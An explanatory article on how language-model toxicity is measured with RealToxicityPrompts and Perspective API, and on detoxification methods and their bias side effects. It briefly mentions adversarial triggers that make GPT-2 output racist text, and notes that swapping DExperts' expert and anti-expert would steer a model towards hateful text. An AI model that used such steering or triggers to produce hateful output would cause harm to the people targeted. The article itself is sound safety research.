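# Neural toxic degeneration: RealToxicityPrompts and the measurement of toxic language model output

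## What is toxic degeneration, and how does RealToxicityPrompts measure it?

Neural toxic degeneration is the tendency of a language model to produce insulting, hateful or threatening text, sometimes after an inoffensive prompt. The name comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They collected about 100,000 sentence openings and counted how often five language models of the time completed them with something toxic. Those models, which included OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, are long obsolete, but the method remained in use, and its quirks considerably affect what the results mean.

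### Language models and toxicity classifiers

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, use the example of a sentence about the water of Walden Pond that breaks off after "so beautifully". Likely next words include "blue", "green" and "clear", but not "refrigerator". To generate text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with updated probabilities. The text a person supplies is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the continuation. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can produce different continuations, and a model that usually finishes a sentence politely may still finish it with a slur one time in fifty.

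Training pushes up the probabilities of the tokens that really came next in the training text. Perplexity measures how well this has worked on a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

Lower perplexity is better. GPT-2 has a perplexity of about 18 on held-out text from its own training corpus, so on average it is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely ones. Perplexity doesn't measure toxicity, but researchers track it when they alter a model to make it less toxic, because a model can also stop swearing if its output becomes incoherent.

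A toxicity classifier is a separate program that gives a piece of text a numerical score. RealToxicityPrompts uses the Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 to help newspapers and websites moderate their comment sections. (The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Perspective's scores run from 0 to 1.

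The score is based on people's ratings of online comments. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs the procedure from interviews and Jigsaw's documentation. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that the training label is the share of raters who called the comment toxic, so six out of ten gives 0.6. A high score therefore means that most readers would probably find the text toxic, not that the text is very toxic. For example, a crude insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

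The published definition is also a little stricter than the one the raters used. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the public wording requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions to raters required only one of the two.

### Building the prompts

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, had already found nonsense prompts that cause GPT-2 to produce racist text. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, had compared how models portray different groups by using 60 templated prompts, each naming a gender, race or sexual orientation. Neither set looks much like what people type into an autocomplete box. Gehman and colleagues wanted a large set of naturally occurring prompts.

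RealToxicityPrompts takes its prompts from the OpenWebText Corpus, a public collection of about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, built to imitate GPT-2's training data. The researchers split the pages into sentences, kept those between 64 and 1,024 characters long, and scored their toxicity with Perspective. Toxic text is rare even online, so a random sample would have contained very little of it. They instead drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. They then split each sentence in half by word count, using the first half as the prompt and the second as the human-written continuation, and scored each half separately with Perspective. The average prompt is about 12 tokens long.

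By design, half of the full sentences scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, but only 21,744 of the prompts did, while 77,272 scored lower. (The total is slightly under 100,000, presumably because the team dropped non-English text and very long prompts.) Fewer prompts score high because they are only the first halves of sentences, and the offending words usually sit in one half, leaving the other clean. The scores of the two halves are slightly anti-correlated (r = −0.08), and the second half scores higher on average, at 0.38 against 0.29.

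This affects what "non-toxic prompt" means in all the results. About 50,000 source sentences scored as toxic, but fewer than 22,000 prompts did, so at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, are the first halves of sentences that scored as toxic when complete. *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper that reused the dataset, similarly cautions that the human continuations score fairly high even after low-scoring prompts because of the sampling strategy. The non-toxic prompts therefore look harmless, but they are not a fair sample of harmless sentence openings.

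### The two metrics

For each prompt, Gehman and colleagues had each model generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. They sampled each token from only the most likely candidates, which together held 90% of the probability (nucleus sampling with a cut-off of 0.9). The 100,000 prompts produced 2.5 million texts per model, far too many for people to read.

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Both depend on the most toxic of the 25 continuations, so they can be high even when a model's typical output is mild. For example, if 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.05 and one scores 0.8, the maximum is 0.8 and the prompt counts fully towards the toxicity probability, but the mean is (24 × 0.05 + 0.8) / 25 = 0.08.

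The term "toxicity probability" is easy to misread. GPT-2's figure for non-toxic prompts is 0.48, which sounds as if the model met every second harmless prompt with abuse. But if each continuation is toxic with probability p, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is

1 − (1 − p)^25

and this reaches 0.48 when p is only about 0.026. One continuation in 39 would be enough. Prompts differ in how dangerous they are, and that can only push the true average up. The curve flattens as p grows, so a handful of very risky prompts can add many toxic continuations while adding little to the toxicity probability. The 2.6% is a floor, then. The ceiling is 48%, which would require that about half of the prompts produce toxic text every single time and the others never. The metric cannot tell these cases apart.

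A low rate of toxic output can still be harmful. *GLaM* says that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would probably be a serious problem for a real application, and an autocomplete tool with millions of users makes a great many suggestions. This is one reason to look at the most toxic of 25 continuations.

Toxicity probability does magnify the classifier's mistakes, though. If a model never produced anything toxic but the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of harmless texts, the model's toxicity probability would be 1 − 0.98^25, or about 0.40.

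It is hard to tell from the score alone how often Perspective makes such mistakes at the 0.5 threshold. Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, which no real body of text resembles. Suppose the scores are exactly right on such an even mix, but are applied to texts of the same kinds of which only 2% are toxic. A text that scores 0.5 then has a 2% chance of being toxic, since 0.5 on an even mix is no evidence either way, and a text that scores 0.9 has a chance of about 16%. Raters in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) also found more benign comments than toxic ones in almost every band of Perspective scores, and roughly equal numbers in the highest. The 0.5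 threshold is best treated as a convention for comparing models, not as the point where text becomes more likely toxic than not.

### What the five models produced

Gehman and colleagues tested GPT-1 (117 million parameters, trained on books), the small version of GPT-2 (124 million, trained on web pages), GPT-3 (175 billion, trained on web pages, books and Wikipedia) and CTRL (1.63 billion). CTRL takes a code that specifies what kind of text to generate. They ran it once with its code for web links and once with its code for Wikipedia, and called the second setup CTRL-Wiki.

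The researchers first had each model generate 10,000 passages without a prompt, starting from only the marker that opens a text. They repeatedly drew random batches from this pool to estimate the expected highest toxicity score in a batch of a given size. For all five models, this expected maximum passed 0.5 within 100 passages, where GPT-2's was 0.65, and for most it passed 0.9 within 1,000. GPT-1 reached high scores in the fewest passages, and CTRL-Wiki stayed well below the others. In batches of 25, the size used with prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 and a toxicity probability of 0.33.

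With prompts, the scores rose and the models drew closer together:

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
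| CTRL-Wiki | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Toxic prompts led to toxic continuations more often. By the same calculation as before, GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.88 means that at least 8% of its continuations were toxic, about three times the minimum for non-toxic prompts. Imitation seems to be part of the reason. GPT-2 was more likely to swear when the prompt contained more swearwords, although the correlation is modest (r = 0.17).

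GPT-3 and the GPT-2 model in the table have practically the same toxicity scores, although GPT-3 has over a thousand times as many parameters. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the scores are similar because OpenAI designed GPT-3's training data to be similar to GPT-2's.

RealToxicityPrompts describes it as surprising that CTRL-Wiki did nearly as badly as the other models once it was given prompts, and at that point describes the model as trained only on Wikipedia. The paper's own account of the set-up makes the result less surprising. CTRL-Wiki is the same network as CTRL with a different control code at the start of the input, and CTRL's training data included OpenWebText, the corpus that supplied the prompts. The Wikipedia code evidently kept the output encyclopaedic when there was no prompt, but a prompt from the wider web was enough to change that. CTRL's earlier training on OpenWebText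 may have contributed.

For 1,225 prompts, each of the five models produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more. For 327 of these, so did every other model in the study, including the versions of GPT-2 that the team had altered to be less toxic. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves. The harmless-looking ones tend to contain an opening quotation mark or to stop in the middle of a stock phrase. One ends with the speaker starting to think that a woman is "full", and the models eventually completed the vulgar idiom. GPT-2's continuations of that prompt scored from 0.02 to 0.93. This is a fair example of toxic degeneration as Perspective measures it, but the category ranges from ordinary swearing to threats of sexual violence, which the models produced in response to other prompts on the list.

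### The authors' check of the classifier

Because the benchmark depends on Perspective, three of the paper's authors checked it by rating two small samples by hand. On 100 documents from OpenWebText, their judgments agreed with the classifier 88% of the time, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with its scores. On 100 texts generated by GPT-2, agreement was 80% and the correlation 0.65. With samples this small, the eight-point gap in agreement could be chance. The fall in correlation is less likely to be, and it fits the concern that Perspective is less reliable on machine-generated text, which is often incoherent, because Jigsaw trained it on comments that people wrote. The check is also limited by having only three raters, all from the team that built the benchmark. It supports Perspective as a rough way to compare models that differ a lot, but gives little reason to trust differences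 of two or three hundredths, such as most of those between GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL in the table.

### Toxic text in the training data

Five quite different models all degenerate, so their training data is an obvious possible cause. Gehman and colleagues scored the corpus OpenAI used to train GPT-2 and its open replica, OpenWebText, each of which holds about 8 million documents. In GPT-2's corpus, 4.3% of documents (about 340,000) scored 0.5 or more, compared with 2.1% in OpenWebText. The higher rate in GPT-2's corpus is surprising, because OpenAI had blocked links from sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit forums. The books used to train GPT-1 appeared more toxic still, with 9.1% of a random sample of 100,000 sentences counted as toxic. This fits GPT-1's high scores, though a rate for sentences is not strictly comparable with a rate for documents.

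The document figures also call for caution because Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any input. This limit hardly affects a 20-token continuation, but a long web page submitted in one piece would be scored only on its opening lines.

The team also traced where the pages came from. At least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, about 3%, came from links shared on forums that Reddit had since banned or quarantined (put behind a warning and restricted access). GPT-2's corpus doesn't include the links its pages came from, so the team searched it for near-duplicates of OpenWebText documents and found at least 2.3 million. Of these, at least 63,000 had appeared on banned or quarantined forums, including 40,000 on the quarantined r/The_Donald and 4,000 on the banned r/WhiteRights. The true counts for GPT-2 may be higher, because these cover only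 the part of its corpus that overlaps with OpenWebText. Pages shared on banned or quarantined forums were more toxic than pages shared elsewhere, although a link on such a forum can lead to an ordinary news story. Among news sites, the less reliable ones tended to have a higher share of toxic pages (a rank correlation of −0.35 between reliability and toxicity).

So GPT-2 had plenty of toxic text to learn from, in forms that a blocklist did not catch. Counting toxic documents does not show how much of the model's behaviour they explain. The same paper provides better evidence by training GPT-2 further on different parts of OpenWebText. The model became less toxic after training on the least toxic pages and more toxic after training on the most toxic ones.

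## How can a model be steered away from toxic text?

Developers can make a language model less toxic by training it further, or by leaving its parameters alone and changing how each token is picked. Gehman and colleagues tried both approaches on GPT-2. Further training on clean text worked fairly well, but simple word filters barely helped. A year later, some of the same researchers published DExperts, which uses two small models to steer a large one. It did much better on the same metrics, and researchers have since used its formula for purposes well beyond toxicity.

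### Five methods tested on GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues compared these methods:

- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) is the further training described above, on the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText (about 150,000 documents).
- Attribute tokens are labels. The team put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker at the start of each document, trained GPT-2 further on the labelled documents, and then began every prompt with the "non-toxic" marker.
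- Vocabulary shifting learns how strongly each token is associated with toxic text, then raises the scores of the harmless tokens during generation.
- A word blocklist sets the probability of a published list of slurs and swearwords to zero.
- PPLM (plug and play language models) uses a toxicity classifier that reads the network's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token. The classifier's gradients show which small changes to those numbers would make the text look less toxic, and the software makes the changes before it picks each token.

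The table gives the toxicity probability for each.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unaltered | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Attribute tokens | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Word blocklist | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| DAPT | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0.17 | 0.49 |

With every word on the blocklist banned, 43% of the non-toxic prompts still led to text that Perspective scored as toxic, so most of the problem doesn't depend on those words. DAPT halved the figure for non-toxic prompts with almost no loss of quality, since GPT-2's perplexity on held-out web text rose only from 18.0 to 18.6. It also doesn't slow generation. PPLM appears to reduce toxicity further, but its figures are not comparable with the others, and it took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2.

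### The problem with the PPLM figures

According to the caption to the paper's results, all toxicity probabilities come from 25 continuations per prompt. But according to the main text, PPLM generated only 10 because it was so slow, and the appendix settings confirm that number. With fewer continuations, there are fewer chances of a toxic one, so PPLM's toxicity probability would be lower even if the method had no effect.

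The size of the error has a limit. If every prompt were equally risky, a toxicity probability of 0.17 over 10 continuations would become

1 − (1 − 0.17)^(25/10) ≈ 0.37

over 25. Prompts differ in risk, which can only lower this number, so the comparable figure lies somewhere between 0.17 and 0.37. For toxic prompts the same calculation gives a range from 0.49 to 0.81. PPLM would still beat unaltered GPT-2, but it might well be worse than DAPT.

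The appendix lists two other differences. PPLM ran on the medium version of GPT-2, which matters little because the team found the small and medium versions about equally toxic. It also sampled from only the 10 most likely tokens at each step, while the other methods used the larger and more varied set that holds 90% of the probability. That restriction probably reduces toxicity by itself, and the paper doesn't test unaltered GPT-2 with the same restriction for comparison.

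A later test suggests that PPLM's effect may be small. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) ran PPLM on GPT-2 Large with 25 continuations and the standard sampling. Its toxicity probability was 0.518, against 0.520 for the unaltered model. This falls short of refuting PPLM, because they had to retrain the classifier for the larger model and could tune the settings on only twenty prompts. Still, DAPT has the best evidence of the five methods.

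### How DExperts works

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. DExperts changes the logits before this step.

It needs two extra models. Liu and colleagues made them by training copies of GPT-2 on a public set of online comments that Jigsaw had released with human ratings. The "expert" learned from 1.4 million comments that no rater had marked as toxic, and the "anti-expert" from 160,000 that at least half of the raters had. At each step the base model, the expert and the anti-expert all read the text so far and produce logits z, z⁺ and z⁻. The software then samples the next token from

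softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

where α sets the strength of the steering. Here is an invented example with three tokens and α = 2, the value used in the main experiments:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, z | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert, z⁺ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Anti-expert, z⁻ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Combined logit | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability before steering | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Probability after steering | 6% | 47% | 47% |

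The same formula can be written with probabilities instead of logits:

new P ∝ P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

This is called a product of experts, because a token ends up likely only if it scores well on every factor. In the example, the expert gives token A a probability of 23% and the anti-expert gives it 58%. The ratio is 0.40, and squaring it gives 0.16, so A keeps about a sixth of its original weight. B and C each have a ratio of 1.81, so their weights more than triple. Rescaling the three weights to add up to 100% gives the last row of the table.

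The method uses an expert because only the ratio of the two small models' probabilities matters. Both models were trained on online comments, so both assign high probability to the chatty phrasing of comment sections. This shared effect cancels out in the ratio, leaving mostly the difference between toxic and harmless comments.

The ratio can also reflect hints that no word list could capture. Liu and colleagues give the example of an unfinished sentence about a man whose advance a woman has rejected, ending in "he grabbed". A model trained on toxic comments gives more weight to "her" as the next word than to "his". In this position "her" leads towards violence, though nobody would put it on a blocklist.

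The ratio is unreliable for rare tokens, though. Suppose the base model gives a nonsensical token a probability of one in a million, and the expert happens to give it 1,000 times the probability that the anti-expert does. With α = 2, the token's weight grows a millionfold, making it one of the most likely next tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the formula only to the base model's most likely tokens, which together hold 90% of its probability. This keeps the text fluent, but it limits DExperts to continuations to which the base model already assigns high probability, so the steered output will still be offensive if all of those are.

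### What DExperts achieved

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) with 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, or 1,000 for PPLM. They also tested GeDi (generative discriminators), another method that guides a large model with a small one. The small model estimates how probable each possible next token would be in toxic and in non-toxic text. GeDi uses Bayes' rule to turn these estimates into the probability that the text will be non-toxic if that token comes next, and favours tokens with a high probability of non-toxic text.

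| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unaltered | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.33 |

The larger GPT-2 XL measures the perplexity of the generated text, which is a rough test of fluency. Steering inevitably raises perplexity somewhat, because GPT-2 XL was trained on the same web pages and assigns lower probability to text that departs from their usual patterns. DExperts with large experts cut the toxicity probability by three quarters, with about the same rise in perplexity as DAPT. GeDi's output was more toxic than that of DExperts and far less fluent. The small experts, with 124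 million parameters each, steered a model six times their size at least as well as the large experts did, but the output was somewhat less fluent.

The large gain in the table shrinks when people judge the output. Liu and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each of 960 pairs of continuations, 240 for each of four comparisons. The workers judged DExperts less toxic than unaltered GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and they found the two equally fluent.

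Much of this gap comes from the metric, which is based on the worst of 25 continuations, while the workers saw continuations drawn at random. If all prompts were equally risky, a toxicity probability of 0.520 would mean that about 2.9% of single continuations are toxic, and 0.128 would mean about 0.5%. Most random pairs would then contain nothing toxic, so the workers would see little difference in toxicity. Another possible reason for the gap is that DExperts is especially good at avoiding what Perspective scores as toxic, because its expert and anti-expert learned from ratings collected by Jigsaw, which also built Perspective.

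*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) repeated the experiment on the small GPT-2 with one continuation per prompt. Without steering, about 4.2% of the continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic by Perspective's score, which fits the earlier minimum of 2.6%. With DExperts, none were. This is consistent with the original toxicity probability of 0.128, which allows up to 99.5% of single continuations to be non-toxic. On prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups that are mostly demeaning without using slurs, 98.5% of the continuations with DExperts were rated non-toxic, although this kind of text is also harder for classifiers to recognise. Steering made generation about ten times slower in the replication, whereas Liu and colleagues measured a slowdown of two to four times.

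### Fewer examples and closed models

Three further experiments tested how little DExperts needs. The first replaced the expert with the base model, which changed the formula to softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻). This version needs no examples of harmless comments, and its toxicity probability was still lower than GeDi's. But perplexity doubled to 52.0 and the output became more repetitive, probably because the style of online comments no longer cancels out. The formula then pushes the text away from everything typical of a comment, including its harmless features.

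The second experiment cut the training data to about 650 comments for each small model, and training took three minutes on one graphics card. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.53 to roughly GeDi's level of 0.36. A website's operators could therefore use a few hundred examples to build an anti-expert that fits their own definition of unacceptable text.

In the third, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada, a small GPT-3 model available to them only through OpenAI's paid interface. They used experts built on GPT-2 to adjust the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens, which the interface returned at each step. This lowered toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111. DAPT and PPLM would not have worked here because they need access to the model's internals.

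The formula can also steer attributes other than toxicity, such as sentiment. With experts trained on positive and negative film reviews, the share of positive continuations after neutral prompts rose from 50% to 94% when the model was steered towards positive text, and fell to 4% when it was steered towards negative text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is easy to abuse, since swapping the expert and the anti-expert would steer a model towards hateful text.

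### What became of the approach

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced proxy-tuning, the most successful descendant of DExperts. It uses the DExperts formula with α = 1 but replaces the two toxicity specialists with two versions of one small model. The expert is the chat version, which its developers trained to follow instructions and behave well, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The anti-expert is the version before that training. The difference between them captures what the training changed, and the formula applies this change to a much larger model that hasn't been trained this way.

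The team used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 to steer the 13- and 70-billion versions. When prompted with hateful statements from ToxiGen, the unsteered large models produced toxic text 70.4% and 67.4% of the time. Proxy-tuning reduced this to 0.1% and 0.0%, practically the same as Meta's own large chat models. In the paper's example, the steered model objects to a list of insults and refuses to continue it, rather than finishing the sentence more politely. Across five tests, including arithmetic and truthfulness, proxy-tuning closed 91% and 88% of the gap between the unsteered models and the chat models. It did less well on arithmetic, where the steered 70-billion model solved 32% of problems, compared with 52% for the real chat version.

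In work on toxicity, DExperts has mostly become a baseline for newer methods to beat. *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) tested the anti-expert-only version on four models with prompts from ToxiGen. On Falcon-7B, this version had the lowest toxicity of any method, cutting the toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.11 by Perspective's score. On GPT-2 XL, the probability only fell from 0.41 to 0.37. The difference is largely due to the researchers' limit on how far perplexity could rise. GPT-2 XL's output deteriorated so quickly that they set the steering strength to 0.1, compared with 1.5 for Falcon. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the full method with both experts, but it shows that the right strength varies a lot between models.

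It also points to a practical weakness. The formula adds logits token by token, so all the models must share a vocabulary, and a model with a different one needs a new anti-expert. Training toxic versions of all four models took Lu and colleagues 23.5 hours of computing time. UniDetox avoids this by using GPT-2 XL and a toxic copy of it to write 640 short texts to which the original assigns a much higher probability than the copy does. Other models, whatever their vocabulary, can then be trained on those texts. UniDetox beat DExperts on the other three models, although its output was noticeably more repetitive in its stronger setting.

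DExperts was still a reference method in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), but *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) ran it only on GPT-2 Large. The researchers did not retrain it for newer Gemma, Qwen and Llama models because they considered it "non-portable".

Some recent work changes a network's internal states, as PPLM does, but without the computationally heavy gradients. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that contribute most to toxic output. They then add a fixed correction to each of those heads at every step. The corrections are computed in advance from pairs of toxic and harmless sentences with the same meaning. They compare the method mainly with unaltered models and an earlier way of choosing the heads, not with DExperts. Two people rated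 a sample of 60 outputs from Llama 3 8B without knowing which method had produced them. The average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.184, a difference of three or four texts at most.

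## Do lower toxicity scores mean less harmful text?

Lower toxicity scores mean less harmful text up to a point. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, brought a model's toxicity scores close to zero and had people rate its output. The human ratings improved too, but by the end most of the texts that still scored as toxic were harmless. The model had become worse at predicting text about women and ethnic minorities, and text in African-American English, a dialect that toxicity classifiers often mistake for abuse. Classifiers also miss a lot of demeaning text that contains no swearwords.

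### Near-zero scores

The DeepMind model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a public collection of web pages already filtered with a list of banned words. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more on Perspective, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training data. Even so, the unaltered model did barely better than GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts.

Welbl and colleagues tried three ways of reducing toxic output, separately and together. They trained new models on only C4 documents with toxicity scores below 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% or 22% of the documents respectively. They also filtered the output by scoring up to four continuations with a separate classifier and returning the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third method was PPLM, which adjusts the network's hidden states during generation.

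| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Training filter, 85% kept | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Training filter, 57% kept | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Training filter, 22% kept | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Training filter (22% kept) and output filter | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 |

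The output filter was the most effective single method, and adding PPLM to the two filters did not improve these figures. The strictest training filter removed 78% of C4, although fewer than 1% of the documents count as toxic at the usual Perspective threshold of 0.5, so nearly everything it removed was below that threshold.

### What human raters found

For the human ratings, the team drew 300 continuations per setting, deliberately including many with high scores and then correcting for this in the averages. The continuations were up to 100 tokens long and ended with a complete sentence, because a 20-token snippet often gives too little context and a word cut off in the middle can look like a swearword. At least three raters judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.48 (1 is perfect agreement and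 0 is chance), which is normal for toxicity ratings. The instructions left open how to treat cases such as sarcasm, quoted abuse or rudeness about Nazis. At some point, 62% of the raters reported that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

Average human ratings and average Perspective scores fell together, so the scores ranked the methods roughly correctly. But after strong detoxification, most individual texts that scored above 0.75 were false positives, meaning harmless texts that the classifier marks as toxic. Examples include a description of a Belgian-style beer (0.90) and an advertisement for learning the double bass and bassoon (0.95). With all three methods combined, only three of the sampled texts scored above 0.75, which is too few to support a precise conclusion about that setting.

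As toxic text becomes rarer, a larger share of the texts a classifier flags are harmless, even if the classifier is as accurate as before. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of a model's output is toxic, 83% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.1%, only 8% of them are. Past that point, a lower score mostly means fewer false positives, and a developer who keeps optimising it is training the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

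Some of those misjudged texts are about minorities. Of the unaltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. For the most heavily filtered model, the share among high-scoring texts was 30.2%. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The filtered model produced fewer high-scoring texts overall, so these larger shares don't mean that it wrote about gay people more often. Not all of these texts were harmless. As a rough check, one of the paper's authors read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

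### The cost to other text

Welbl and colleagues measured the side effects with the loss per token, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. On Wikipedia articles, the strictest training filter raised the loss from 2.87 to 3.14, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 18 to 23. A model with 417 million parameters, less than a third as many as the filtered model, did about as well when trained on all of C4. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the filtered model's accuracy dropped from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the small model's 41.9%. Some of the increase in loss was intended, since the loss rose by 0.90 on toxic documents and by only 0.17 on the least toxic ones. Raters also found the filtered model's writing nearly as fluent as before.

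But the loss rose more for some groups than for others. The unaltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on those about women. Among four American ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest for the unaltered model to predict, with a loss of 3.46 against 3.68 for text about European Americans, but its loss increased the most after filtering. The unaltered model also had a higher loss on tweets in AAE (5.53) than on tweets in White-aligned English (4.77), probably because AAE makes up only 0.07% of C4, and filtering widened that gap.

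The dialect of a prompt also affected the scores. With tweets as prompts, the unaltered model's toxicity probability was 0.72 for AAE and 0.59 for White-aligned English. After filtering, it was 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters gave similar average toxicity ratings for both dialects, 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 after. This suggests that the dialect itself raised Perspective's scores. That would fit its scores for the tweets themselves, which were above 0.5 for 27.9% of those in AAE and 15.4% of those in White-aligned English. The evidence is weak, though, because the raters saw only 100 texts per setting. If all prompts were equally likely to produce toxic text, 0.72 and 0.59 would mean that about 5% and 3.5% of single continuations were toxic, and 100 texts are far too few to detect such a difference.

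### Why a small rise in loss proves little

By the same measure, the output filter seems to degrade the model very little. Choosing the best of four samples raised the loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 per token, with little difference between groups. Welbl and colleagues warn that this result is not reassuring, because even a grossly biased filter would barely change the loss.

Suppose a filter accepts every text it likes and accepts a text it dislikes only with probability ε, drawing a new sample after each rejection. If the model originally produced a text x with probability p(x), it now produces it with probability

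p(x) × c(x) / Z

where c(x) is either 1 or ε, and Z is the overall share of samples accepted. Z can't exceed 1 and c(x) can't be less than ε, so the new probability is at least ε × p(x). Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives

rise in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

A filter that rejects nine out of ten texts that mention women (ε = 0.1) could make such texts up to ten times rarer in the output. But for a text of 50 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 2.30 / 50, or about 0.046 per token, because the penalty applies once per text and is averaged over all its tokens. A large rise in loss for one group is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small rise is little evidence either way.

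### Where the bias comes from

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar damage in GPT-2 with other methods. They compared harmless tweets in White-aligned English with equivalents in African American English (AAE), and also tested 1,000 harmless tweets that name minority identities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets naming minorities. With GeDi, which steers a model using a smaller one, stronger detoxification increased the bias. The ratio of perplexity on AAE to perplexity on White-aligned English rose from about 3 before steering to almost 400 at the highest strength tested.

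Crowd workers then compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets with those of unaltered GPT-2. They found every method less toxic, but also found the detoxified models more likely to change the subject after an AAE prompt. The methods learned from online comments but had to continue tweets, which probably explains some of the general drop in quality but doesn't explain why AAE fared worse.

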